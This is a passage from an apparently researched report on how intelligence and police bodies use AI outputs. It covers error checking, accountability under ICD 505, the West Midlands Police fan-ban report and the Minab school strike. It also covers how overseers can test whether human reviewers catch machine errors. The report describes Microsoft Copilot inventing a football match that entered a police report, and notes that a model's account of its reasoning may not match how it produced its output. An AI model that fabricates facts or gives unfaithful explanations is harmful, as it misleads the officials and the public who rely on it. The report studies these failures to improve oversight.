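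The last row assumes a second program that catches 80 per cent of false claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones. It would send 156 claims to the reviewers. Only about a quarter of those would be false, but checking them would still be much the best use of the reviewers' time. The figures are invented, and the result depends on the second program making different mistakes from the first. If both programs lose the same caveat, the claim goes through unflagged. The CIA's planned co-workers would have this weakness if one model both drafted the text and compared it with the tradecraft standards.

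The reviewers could also concentrate on the claims that matter most. If they spent ten minutes reading each draft and picked out the six claims its judgement depended on, they would have just over four minutes to check each one.

None of these methods detects omissions. Opening 20 unused reports per draft to look for them would take another 67 hours, so the agency would do better to reduce the text that needs review. Limiting each draft to 20 claims would cut a complete check from 80 hours to 27. At the SCSP event, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, said analysts should be free to experiment as long as unrefined output does not reach policymakers. By that rule, the office could treat most of the 40 drafts as working notes and fully check only the dozen it meant to issue.

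The Cipher Brief describes the same bottleneck, in which an analyst receives machine-generated correlations in seconds and then waits hours or days for other agencies, source checks and approval. It proposes redesigning those stages. Some of the delay is probably waste, but some of it gives a person time to find the dockworker's report. Staffing may also tighten, since Ellis said in September that he wants the CIA to have a "minimal" workforce in five years, although the agency was meeting its hiring goals at the time.

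### Testing a model on the analysis itself

The 2 per cent error rate above is only an illustration, and the accounts of Ellis's speech don't include an actual rate. The closest evidence in earlier sections is Sánchez's test, in which leading models often failed on questions that needed five linked look-ups. Intelligence assessments often depend on chains of that length, but his questions had definite answers that software could grade.

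An agency could run a closer test on its own archive. It would take old questions whose outcomes it now knows, give a model only the reports available at the time, and ask reviewers to grade the model's drafts alongside the original assessments without knowing which were which. The outcomes would have to be more recent than the model's training data, or its drafts might draw on hindsight. The reviewers should also count the important reports that each draft left out, because a comparison of prose quality would favour the model.

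Ellis has said that analysts are already working out how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. The Cipher Brief lists four questions that follow from this: how to source AI-assisted analysis, how much confidence to attach to it, how to separate the machine's synthesis from human judgement, and what standards should govern AI text in finished intelligence.

### Delegating to AI as to an expert

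Some intelligence officers have proposed new ways of organising analysis around AI. To compare their proposals, suppose the agency told the minister the launcher was real and it turned out to be a decoy. What could anyone in the agency then explain about the mistake?

In *AI and Expertise*, an article from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin describes intelligence itself as a form of delegation. Decision-makers hand over "their senses and sense-making" because they cannot attend another country's deliberations or watch its missiles themselves. On this view, an analyst who gives work to AI is delegating, as decision-makers have always done to analysts and as analysts do to linguists and imagery specialists.

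After the mistake at the port, she could explain why she gave the model this task, what material and instructions it had, and how well it had done on similar tasks, which is roughly how a minister would defend relying on the agency. But she could not explain why the model's output favoured a launcher over a decoy. A human expert asked for their reasons might misremember them, but she could check the answer against the expert's notes and other work. A model's explanation of its output may not reflect how it produced that output.

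When an agency delegates work without an explanation of how the machine reached its answer, it therefore needs a record of the machine's performance instead. As with calibration tables, an agency can build this record much more easily for translation than for judgements about whether a government would build a fake launcher.

### Software-defined intelligence

William Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, wants to change how agencies produce analysis. His *Agile Analysis* (2023) sets out a seven-step process in which analysts and collection experts work in one team with data engineers and software developers. He was responding to what he calls the "democratization of intelligence", in which private companies can sell satellite imagery and even intercepted signals that only governments used to have. His *Software-Defined Intelligence* extends the idea from analysis to the whole craft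 of intelligence. He describes six forms of it, proposes investments and policy changes, and warns that US agencies could become obsolete without change.

Engineers call a network "software-defined" when code controls functions that used to be fixed in the equipment. For the port, this could mean that the team writes its method as code, including which sources to search, how to weigh them and when to ask for a new image. If the code consists of readable rules, a person could explain the mistake very well, because she could rerun the method more exactly than any analyst can rerun her own thinking. Using the same version and the same data, she could find that no rule required a check for decoys, and add one.

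The advantage shrinks if one of the steps is "ask a language model to weigh the evidence". She could then show which step produced the wrong answer, but not why. The missile analyst may also be unable to read the code and need a developer who knows nothing about missiles to explain it. An agency that worked this way would need them to review the method together before anyone relied on it.

### Replacing the finished report with a record

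*After the Intelligence Cycle*, the essay in The Cipher Brief that would make the record of the reasoning the main product, goes furthest. Its authors, who build intelligence programmes, want analysts to store each judgement as structured data when they make it. The data would include the reliability of a source, the credibility of what it reported and how much weight the analyst gave it. The essay predicts five "ruptures" with the traditional process:

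1. The record of the reasoning becomes more valuable than the finished assessment.
2. Analysis continues all the time instead of working towards a publication date.
3. Agencies can measure how accurate their analysts are, and so improve.
4. Analysts can tailor their work to an individual decision-maker.
5. Evaluating sources and making judgements become a single operation.

The authors compare the analyst to a trader who adjusts her positions all day, and they want decision-makers to be able to query the latest judgements through a chat system. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, similarly proposes running collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time.

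A good record would explain the mistake at the port better than the other two proposals would. It might show that the analyst gave the photograph a high weight and put the chance of a decoy at 10 per cent because she had no reporting on fake launchers. The reviewer could then see which judgement went wrong. But this works only if a person made the judgements. If a model filled in the weights, they would be another machine output that needed explaining, and their neat format could make them look more carefully considered than they were.

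Continuous updating also creates a problem that dated reports do not have. If the estimated chance of a decoy was 10 per cent on Monday and 40 per cent on Wednesday, an inquiry would need to know which figure the minister saw. The authors want each judgement kept as the analyst made it, so that nobody can soften it in hindsight. The agency would also need to keep the chat system's answers, because the minister may have read only those.

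The essay claims that its approach would make analytic accuracy measurable "for the first time in history". This is too strong, because Philip Tetlock's forecasting projects, which the essay mentions, had already scored people's predictions against outcomes. Elsewhere the essay is more careful and says that the structure does not in itself make analysts more accurate. Finding out whether they are more accurate also takes a long time. If a perfectly calibrated analyst makes 50 judgements at 70 per cent, anywhere from 57 to 83 per cent of them could easily come true through chance variation alone. At one such judgement a month, she would need more than four years to make all 50.

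The Cipher Brief has also published a more conservative proposal, *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, which calls for agencies to reaffirm the core principles of tradecraft while modernising how analysts apply them. For the port, that could mean keeping the finished assessment and attaching a short record of the few judgements that decided it. The minister would still get one dated paragraph, and the reviewer would have the reasons for the 10 per cent without searching through every weight the analyst had assigned.

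## Who is accountable, and is it fair to hold them so?

Official rules hold people accountable for what detectors and language models produce, because an inquiry cannot question or discipline the systems themselves. The rules are less specific about who should answer for which mistakes, and some of the people held accountable may have had no way of knowing that an output was wrong.

### What the rules require

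The main American rule is Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 505 on AI, which Avril Haines signed as Director of National Intelligence on 17 January 2025. It says that intelligence personnel "shall remain responsible and accountable" for the analysis, decisions and outcomes they derive from AI. They must also understand the appropriate use of each system they work with, and they are accountable for using it that way. They must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace a system's findings when appropriate.

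ODNI later amended ICD 505 to match President Trump's executive orders of 20 January 2025. It called the amendments technical, and the amended text keeps these duties. ODNI still listed the directive in July 2026, and there seems to be no public notice that it had withdrawn or replaced it by October. However, ODNI was drafting new AI standards in the spring, so the wording could change.

"Personnel" covers both the head of the CIA and a new analyst, and the directive does not specify how to divide blame for a mistake between them. Instead, ODNI tells each agency to set up its own process for identifying who is accountable when a system gives an inaccurate output. The agency's chief AI officer runs that process, and the agency's head must make sure staff have the AI skills their jobs require.

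The closest British equivalent is non-binding advice from Hughes and colleagues to hold the assessing organisation ultimately responsible. Doing so makes it harder for an agency to blame one junior analyst, but it can also mean that no individual has to explain a judgement.

### Knowledge and control

Philosophers since Aristotle have generally excused people who could not have known what they were doing or could not have done otherwise. By that standard, it is fair to blame an analyst for passing on a machine's error only if she could have known about it and could have done something about it.

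ICD 505 has a clause for each condition, but satisfying both on paper can still leave the analyst helpless. Knowing a system's appropriate use does not tell her how often it is wrong. If the model owner never tested the launcher detector against decoys, the analyst cannot learn how it handles them by reading the rules more carefully. But if the test results were available and she never asked for them, her ignorance was partly her fault and excuses much less.

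The right to reject an output also means little without time to examine it. Suppose a manager expects an analyst to process 60 outputs in a six-hour shift, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. She can properly check only 24. Because of the manager's quota, the other 36 will go through without a proper check, whichever ones she chooses.

Even an analyst with enough time will miss some errors. Suppose she relies on 1,000 machine translations a year, 20 of them contain a serious mistake, and careful analysts catch half of such mistakes, so a careful analyst lets through about ten a year. Investigators who trace a disaster to one of those ten learn very little about whether she was careless. They would learn a lot if they found that she had let through 18 of the 20, because a careful analyst would do that badly by chance only about once in 5,000 years. But to find out how many she misses, somebody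 has to check a large sample of her work, including the cases that did no harm.

### A football match that never took place

Official inquiries have established one case in which a claim invented by an AI tool entered an intelligence product. The case involved a British police force, not a national intelligence agency.

In October 2025 West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, which helps the city council judge risks at sports grounds, about a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the group recommended that no Maccabi fans attend. It met again on 24 October to reconsider, and for that meeting the police supplied a written report of their information and intelligence. In it, the police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United in November 2023, but that match never took place.

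Cooke (2026) gave the chief inspector of constabulary's preliminary findings in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. The chief constable had told inspectors that the force did not use AI for the report, but someone else from the force told them that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the report, most of which exaggerated the violence when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024.

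The false match appeared in writing only after the decision to exclude the fans, so it cannot have caused that decision. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that a police letter of 10 October, six days before the decision, already contained claims about Amsterdam that came partly from an AI search. The committee saw some of its evidence in confidence, so outsiders cannot easily tell exactly which claims came from Copilot. Cooke said the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, although the commanders would have had them in mind. He also found that the force had real grounds for concern about protests and that confirmation bias had influenced its assessments. On this evidence, the machine's errors supported a conclusion that officers already favoured and might well have reached without Copilot.

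The two conditions give different answers for different people:

- **The person who ran the search** could have discovered in a few minutes, from any list of fixtures, that the match was invented.
- **The force's intelligence staff** had little chance to catch it. Some of the material bypassed their unit, and the commander in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report.
- **The chief constable** did not know about Copilot when he told Parliament on 6 January that the force did not use AI, and the Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it. But its members had asked him about AI five weeks earlier, and he could have found out. They called this "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".
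- **The safety advisory group** could not have known about the search, but the events in Amsterdam were on public record. The committee said the group had accepted the police recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards.

The evidence the committee saw suggests that nobody had authorised the use of Copilot and that senior officers did not hear about it at first. This makes the searcher's position worse. When an agency approves a tool, a model owner has tested it and can warn its users. Someone who secretly uses an unapproved tool has no such help and also prevents colleagues from allowing for its faults.

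The chief constable retired in January. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, announced it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. It saw signs of possible gross misconduct by three of the five: the former chief constable, the senior officer who took the lead in compiling the report, and the staff member, who allegedly found inaccurate information through AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer. In January its director general had said that both those who prepared the report and those who delivered it had to make sure it was true, according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*.

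### The school at Minab

AI's role is less well established in a far graver case. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Bloomberg reported, citing officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry, that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery contributed to the strike. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, so the public has only anonymous accounts of it. Pentagon officials intend to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

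The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* recounts Bloomberg's findings. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a separate system. Some staff at US Central Command apparently expected the Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 kinds of data, to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

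Other safeguards had weakened. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an earlier report, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. Its headline seems to contradict Bloomberg's report, but Bloomberg's sources also describe human failures: some people left the database out of date, and others trusted software to make up for it. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school.

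If Bloomberg's account is right, the analyst who noticed in 2019 that the site had changed did not control the target list, and the staff who could have removed the school when they prepared the list did not have the analyst's note. On these facts, the analyst can hardly be blamed, and how much blame the targeting staff deserve depends on what they could reasonably have checked in the time they had. The military is most clearly at fault, because it kept two systems that did not share such information and let staff assume that Maven would catch the discrepancy.

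That check was apparently possible. A source cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* said Palantir later built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target for reasons to rule it out.

### Blaming the person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named one way blame goes to the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for what it did, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the system and the people behind it.

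One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel led the operators to believe it was shut, because the indicator light showed only whether the valve had received the command to close. An analyst can make the same kind of mistake by taking a box marked "launcher" to show that a launcher is there, when it shows only that a score passed a threshold.

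The best reply is that an analyst, unlike a bystander, decides whether to rely on the output, signs the assessment, and gets the credit when it is right. Intelligence officers have always had to answer for judgements based on informants they never met. Accepting "the machine told me" as a sufficient excuse would also give analysts less reason to look further. Even at Three Mile Island, temperature readings near the valve suggested that it was open, and the operators explained them away.

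This reply works only where the analyst had something to check the output against. The operators had other instruments, and the person who ran the Copilot search had lists of fixtures. An analyst with an hour to write, a machine translation of a call in a language she does not know, and no linguist available has nothing comparable. It would be fair to blame her for hiding that nobody had checked the translation, but not for missing an error in it.

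Elish's examples show that misplaced blame can happen, but they don't show how common it is. In the West Midlands, the head of the force left his post and the staff member now faces one of the most serious allegations, so people at both the top and bottom of the hierarchy have been blamed. That may be unusual, because the case became a national scandal that drew in Parliament and the home secretary.

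### Can nobody be responsible?

Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. But a learning system picks up its behaviour from data, so neither its makers nor its operators can predict what it will do in every new case. The machine itself cannot deserve blame. Matthias therefore concluded that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm it does, although somebody would have been if an ordinary machine had caused it.

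Daniel Tigard replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible, including demanding reasons from them, can cope with such systems. Nobody could have predicted which empty tiles the launcher detector would flag, for example, but the model owner had predicted from a test that it would flag about 1 per cent of them. An official who approves a system knowing its error rate has chosen to accept those errors, much as a health minister who approves a vaccine accepts a known rate of side effects.

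A small gap probably remains, because a well-tested system may fail in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, and then nobody deserves blame. The agency's head should still have to explain what happened, correct the assessment and make sure that future tests check for the fault, because someone can be accountable for a mistake without being to blame for it.

The gap at Minab would be of an older kind that doesn't depend on machines. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in 1980 as the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Crootof (2026), writing for Lawfare, compares the school strike with mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021, which the government called a "tragic incident" and a "tragic mistake". She expected the government to describe Minab in similar terms.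 Such language implies that the deaths were an accident nobody could have prevented, but Bloomberg's sources listed several points at which someone could have prevented them.

### Oversight that people cannot perform

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared what 41 policies expected of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. He argues that the policies therefore give false reassurance, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, which shifts responsibility for the system's failures to that person.

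Green's objection also applies to ICD 505, which came later and requires that personnel be able to challenge and reject findings. Many of the experiments described earlier support the objection, because people in them often followed wrong advice even when it came with an explanation.

But the same experiments suggest that human oversight can work when the person is skilled or the check is quick. A minister also needs to be able to question someone about an assessment, and removing the analyst's duty to check would not give the minister anyone better to question.

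Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants an agency to show in advance that using the algorithm is appropriate and that there is evidence its overseers can do their job. The public would then review that case before the agency could adopt the system. Secret agencies could not open the case to the public, but a parliamentary or congressional committee with security clearance might review it instead.

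An agency could start testing now whether its analysts' checks work, by planting 20 errors in a month of ordinary machine-learning outputs and counting how many each analyst catches. If analysts typically catch 17, it is reasonable to treat their checks as a safeguard and to expect an explanation from someone who catches only 5. If nearly everyone catches 5, the agency has no working safeguard, and disciplining the analyst who missed a harmful error would not make the checks reliable.

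### Does accountability make people more careful?

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether accountability changes how people use an automated aid. Students did a simulated flying task with an aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave wrong instructions. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of the unreported problems and followed fewer of the wrong instructions. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, did not produce this improvement. An agency that mainly holds analysts accountable for their daily output may therefore lose the benefit.

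The students had gauges that gave the correct information and took seconds to read, so they could find the error and act on it. The experiment therefore supports holding people accountable when they can do both, but it gives no reason to think that accountability helps an analyst who has nothing to check an output against.

In an earlier study by the same researchers, however, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but this was a correlation, and more careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. A directive stating that analysts are accountable may likewise have little effect on experienced analysts who already take their responsibilities seriously.

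Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found in 1989 that people who expected to justify their views thought in more complex ways if they did not know what their audience believed. If they knew, they moved their stated views towards the audience's. If they had already committed to a position, they spent their effort defending it. In a 1999 review of such research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know, and when that audience is well informed, wants accuracy and cares about how they reached their judgement.

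Analysts are poorly held to account by a minister who is known to want proof of a missile test, or by an inquiry they hear about only after the assessment has gone out. It is much better for them to answer to a reviewer who asks about their reasoning before they have settled on a conclusion.

An agency also has to decide whether analysts should answer for their process (how they reached a judgement) or for the outcome (whether it proved right). ICD 505 makes personnel accountable for both analysis and outcomes without saying how to balance them. Much of the early research favoured process, because people who answer only for results can become defensive. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov et al., 2017) reports more mixed results from a ten-month tournament, in which more than a thousand forecasters were randomly assigned to answer for process, outcome,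 both or neither. Forecasters who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the difference grew over time. Those who answered for process were better at sharing knowledge that helped other people. Those who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and better at sharing knowledge than the outcome group.

This was a forecasting tournament, in which people made many predictions and soon learned the results. Analysts can likewise answer for outcomes when they make many similar judgements that somebody later checks, such as whether flagged vehicles are launchers. A single judgement about what a government intends is different, because a careful analyst may be wrong and a careless one right. An inquiry into that judgement should look mainly at the analyst's process. It should examine the reasoning itself as well as the records, since an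 analyst who answers only for process may learn to document poor reasoning perfectly.

Fear of punishment can also lead people to conceal mistakes. To counter this, American aviation accepts confidential reports from pilots and waives some penalties when they promptly report an unintentional violation. An intelligence agency could likewise be much more lenient with an analyst who reports passing on a machine's error than with one who conceals it. In the West Midlands, early disclosure would have kept the chief constable from giving Parliament wrong information about the false claim, though it would not have undone the claim itself.

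### Dividing the duties

A fair division of duties gives each one to someone with the knowledge and power to carry it out. ICD 505 already covers some of the duties below, such as the agency head's duty to train staff. The directive binds agencies, so a vendor's duties have to come mainly from its contract.

| Who | Main duties | When it is fair to blame them |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Keep to the approved use, check the material that the judgement depends on, and say what nobody has checked | The error was visible in material that she had the time and skill to check, or she hid a gap |
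| Reviewing manager | Allow enough time for checking, and question the main evidence before the assessment goes out | He set a workload that made checking impossible, or approved a draft without asking what it rested on |
| Model owner | Test the system on the agency's own material, retest it after changes, and warn users of faults | An ordinary test would have revealed the fault, or users never heard about a fault that the owner knew of |
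| Vendor | Disclose known limits and every change that could affect results | It concealed a limit or a change, or claimed more than its tests supported |
| Agency head | Pay for testing and review, train staff, and make sure that every duty belongs to someone | They accepted a known danger, or left a necessary check to nobody |
| Decision-maker | Read the stated likelihood and confidence, and ask what remains unchecked | He treated the judgement as firmer than it was, or demanded an answer before anyone could check it |

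The Minab case shows why the contract matters. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government was responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, but that users can come to expect more of AI systems than the contract requires. If a contract makes the government responsible for a check, the agency should tell its staff and name the person who does it.

### One error, traced to its source

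Suppose the vehicle at the port turns out to be a crane carrier with its lifting gear folded away. The minister has already expelled the country's ambassador because of the mistaken identification, and an inquiry is tracing the decision back through the record.

The analyst assessed that the vehicle was likely to be a launcher and put the chance at 65 per cent. She had started from the page about the detector's limits, which listed 8 per cent of flags with similar scores as launchers, and her other evidence raised that to 65 per cent. The page described a June test of version 4. In August the agency installed version 5, for which the vendor had changed how the detector calculated scores. With version 5, only 2 per cent of flags with similar scores are launchers.

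That difference was enough to reverse the judgement, although the analyst's reasoning from the outdated number was sound. Her other evidence had raised the odds of a launcher about 21-fold, from 8 to 92 up to 65 to 35. The same evidence applied to odds of 2 to 98 gives a chance of about 30 per cent, which is "unlikely" on both the American and the British scales.

The vendor did its duty by describing the change in its release notes. The model owner installed the new version without testing it and left the old page in use. On those facts, most of the blame belongs to the model owner. If the inquiry finds two emails in which the model owner asked for staff to run the test, and a reply from the agency's head refusing them, much of the blame moves to the head. The model owner keeps some of it, because they could still have kept version 4 or added a warning to the page at no cost.

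The analyst's share of the blame is small. Her record of the output has "version 5" where the page has "version 4", so in principle she could have noticed. But nobody had told her that the difference mattered, and her attention was on a photograph of a quay. She would deserve more blame if she had dismissed a software warning about the mismatch. The same applies to her reviewer.

The minister could not have known that the figure was wrong. But he had read that the agency had low confidence, could not rule out a decoy and had requested a thermal image that might change its view. If he expelled the ambassador without waiting for the image, he is accountable for that choice, and would be even if the launcher had been real.

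If the vendor had left the change out of its release notes, the agency would have had no warning, and the vendor would carry much of the blame. The model owner would still have to explain why a new version went into use untested, because a test would have exposed the change.

The model owner also has to find every assessment since August that relied on version 5 and tell its authors. Otherwise analysts could keep using the outdated figure, as they did fabricated reporting on Iraq, and it could affect far more assessments than one informant could.

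## What should internal oversight examine?

In the port example, the inquiry discovered the untested version of the detector only after the minister had expelled an ambassador. Internal overseers, such as auditors, inspectors general and civil-liberties officers, should find such faults sooner. They work for the agency or its parent body but did not produce the work they examine. Since they cannot repeat every analyst's checks, they have to choose what to examine. They can most easily confirm that a person approved each output, but an approval shows only who was responsible, not whether that person checked anything.

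### What ICD 505 tells agencies to do

ICD 505, the American directive on AI, sets rules for overseeing systems and for the people who use them. ODNI gives each agency six duties that are most relevant to internal oversight.

| Duty | What the agency must do | What the directive leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Audit its AI periodically for performance and compliance | How often, and by what method |
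| Model registry | Record every model in a central inventory | What each entry contains, which ODNI's chief AI officer decides |
| Impact assessments | Assess its AI in line with the 2024 presidential memorandum and framework | What to do if a president withdraws them |
| Misuse reports | Let staff report misuse, anonymously where appropriate | What counts as misuse |
| Ongoing testing | Test for unexpected changes in performance | How often, if not continuously |
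| Waivers | Report each waiver to ODNI's chief AI officer within three days | When a waiver is justified |

An agency can grant itself a waiver to skip one of the minimum safeguards. It has three days after issuing or renewing the waiver to report it to ODNI, so ODNI normally learns of it afterwards. ODNI's civil-liberties officer can also see the waivers, but the directive doesn't explicitly give ODNI or the officer the power to overturn them. Overseers should pay particular attention to renewals, because an agency that has renewed a waiver for two years is no longer treating it as an exception.

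The directive also separates two easily confused kinds of approval. An agency must approve each AI system for a particular use, and software usually also needs accreditation, which mainly concerns whether it is secure enough to run on the agency's network. The launcher detector could pass every security test and still be wrong eleven times in twelve, so an overseer should ask to see the evidence for each approval.

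Another clause requires an agency to give ODNI at least 30 days' notice of a planned system change that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. That notice might have warned other American agencies about version 5 of the detector, but it would not have helped the analyst at the agency that installed it.

The biggest gap is in checking the people who review outputs. The directive's "Oversight" section covers privacy, civil liberties and unintended bias, so a civil-liberties officer could follow it fully without learning how often analysts accept false outputs. The audits cover performance, but an agency could meet that requirement by testing only the detector and not the specialists who are supposed to catch its mistakes.

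### The memorandum it was built on

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), issued on 24 October 2024, directed agencies to use AI for national security while protecting privacy, safety and civil liberties. A companion framework issued the same day restricted some uses of AI and set minimum practices for managing its risks. ICD 505 requires agencies to follow both.

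The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the companion framework. It is less clear whether it covers ICD 505, but that directive takes its authority from laws and an older executive order, and ODNI still listed it a month later.

If ICD 505 does survive, its impact assessments and minimum practices depend on 2024 documents that are no longer in force. The audits, registry, misuse reports and testing do not depend on those documents. Waivers are exemptions from the minimum practices, so if those practices have lapsed, the three-day rule may apply to little. ODNI may have avoided this problem by copying the practices into the risk framework that ICD 505 required it to create, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

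The White House ordered replacements, with a new policy for governing AI in national security systems due within 90 days, on 3 September, and a risk strategy and standard testing methods due within 120 days, on 3 October. As of 7 October, there seems to be no public sign of any of them. They may be late, classified or still under review, since the testing methods go to White House officials before publication. In the meantime, an agency could avoid a gap by voluntarily continuing to apply the old minimum practices.

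### What overseers in other countries have published

Several American allies have independent external bodies that inspect their intelligence agencies. These bodies' published work on AI covers governance much more thoroughly than the accuracy of reviewed outputs.

Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security examined six agencies' use of AI between January and April 2024. *Preliminary Inquiry* (Jessup, 2024) found no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights, and reported that the agencies were not using AI to act or decide autonomously. It mentioned automation bias as a challenge and recommended that agencies keep improving their governance and make their systems easier to audit. Because the inquiry relied on written questions and follow-up discussions, it could establish that an agency had a policy of human review but not whether the reviewers caught mistakes.

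New Zealand's Inspector-General examined the country's two agencies in more detail, though most of the findings are classified. Horsley (2026), in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, found that neither agency relied on AI outputs for decisions. They used AI for jobs such as sorting large amounts of data for people to analyse. Guidance on the tools was scattered across the agencies' document systems, and Horsley wanted one authoritative, up-to-date source for each tool. In the port example, such a source might have kept the analyst from applying a page about version 4 to version 5. On human checking, Horsley reports only an "impression" in the public summary that both agencies understood the need for it.

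In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees surveillance powers, so it limits its interest in AI to how public authorities use it with those powers (IPCO, 2025). IPCO could therefore give little attention to a tool that summarises reports an agency already holds, since such a tool may raise few concerns about surveillance, though many about accuracy.

The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), by IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, is the most practical British document, though it is not IPCO policy. It lists questions for each stage of a model's life, from the first idea to the use of its results. These include whether human inspection is achievable or outputs arrive too fast, what training users have, whether one model's results go into another without human intervention, and how people report harm that follows from an output. The panel wrote the aid to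 judge whether a use of AI is proportionate, but an auditor could put the same questions to an agency to examine accuracy.

Canada has published the least, and its National Security and Intelligence Review Agency seems to have published no report on AI. The agency did describe its activities on AI so far and its plans for further research at a meeting in London in October 2025, according to FIORC's *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council*. The oversight bodies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, met there to compare their work.

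None of these documents gives the share of false outputs that an agency's reviewers caught. The classified versions may include it. If they don't, the overseers have confirmed that people review the outputs but have not found out how much difference the review makes.

### What a 95 per cent acceptance rate hides

Suppose a translation tool produces 1,000 outputs in a month, of which 900 are right and 100 contain a serious mistake. Analysts review all of them.

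| | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 880 | 70 | 950 |
| Rejected | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The agency could truthfully report that a person reviewed every translation and accepted 95 per cent of them, but this would make the tool and the supervision sound better than they were. The reviewers accepted 70 of the 100 wrong translations and rejected 20 good ones. The share of wrong translations fell only from 10 per cent to 7.4 per cent among those accepted (70 ÷ 950). The reviewers made the right decision 910 times, compared with 900 if they had accepted everything without looking.

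Those ten extra correct decisions may still be worth the effort, because accepting a false translation can do more harm than discarding a good one. But the overseer cannot judge this from the acceptance rate, which would be the same if the reviewers were much better or much worse.

| Reviewers who accept 950 of 1,000 | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
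| Best possible | 900 | 50 | 50% |
| The example | 880 | 70 | 70% |
| Rejecting at random | 855 | 95 | 95% |
| Worst possible | 850 | 100 | 100% |

Even if all 50 rejections were correct, they could have stopped at most half of the errors. An overseer who knows from testing that about 10 per cent of outputs are wrong can therefore tell at once that many errors are getting through.

Like acceptance rates, signatures don't show that review catches errors, since people in the experiments described earlier often followed wrong advice. Overseers should focus most on whether review reduces the number of wrong outputs that reach the finished assessment while keeping nearly all the right ones. They still need to check privacy and legality separately, since an accurate system can be unlawful.

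### Finding the errors that reviewers accepted

The table above assumes that someone knows which outputs are wrong, but in practice overseers have to find out. Five kinds of evidence can help. There is little published research on how well they work in intelligence agencies, so the numbers below are illustrations.

**Known errors in exercises.** The overseer gives reviewers 450 correct translations mixed with 50 wrong ones, so that errors are as common as in real work. If the reviewers accept 35 of the 50, the estimated miss rate is 70 per cent, and the true rate is probably between 56 and 81 per cent. The overseer also counts how many correct translations they reject. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a missing "not", because reviewers would easily spot nonsense. Reviewers probably take more care when they know they are in an exercise, so they may do worse in everyday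 work. Airport security avoids this problem by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. An intelligence agency that did the same with live work would have to remove each planted error before anyone could use the translations.

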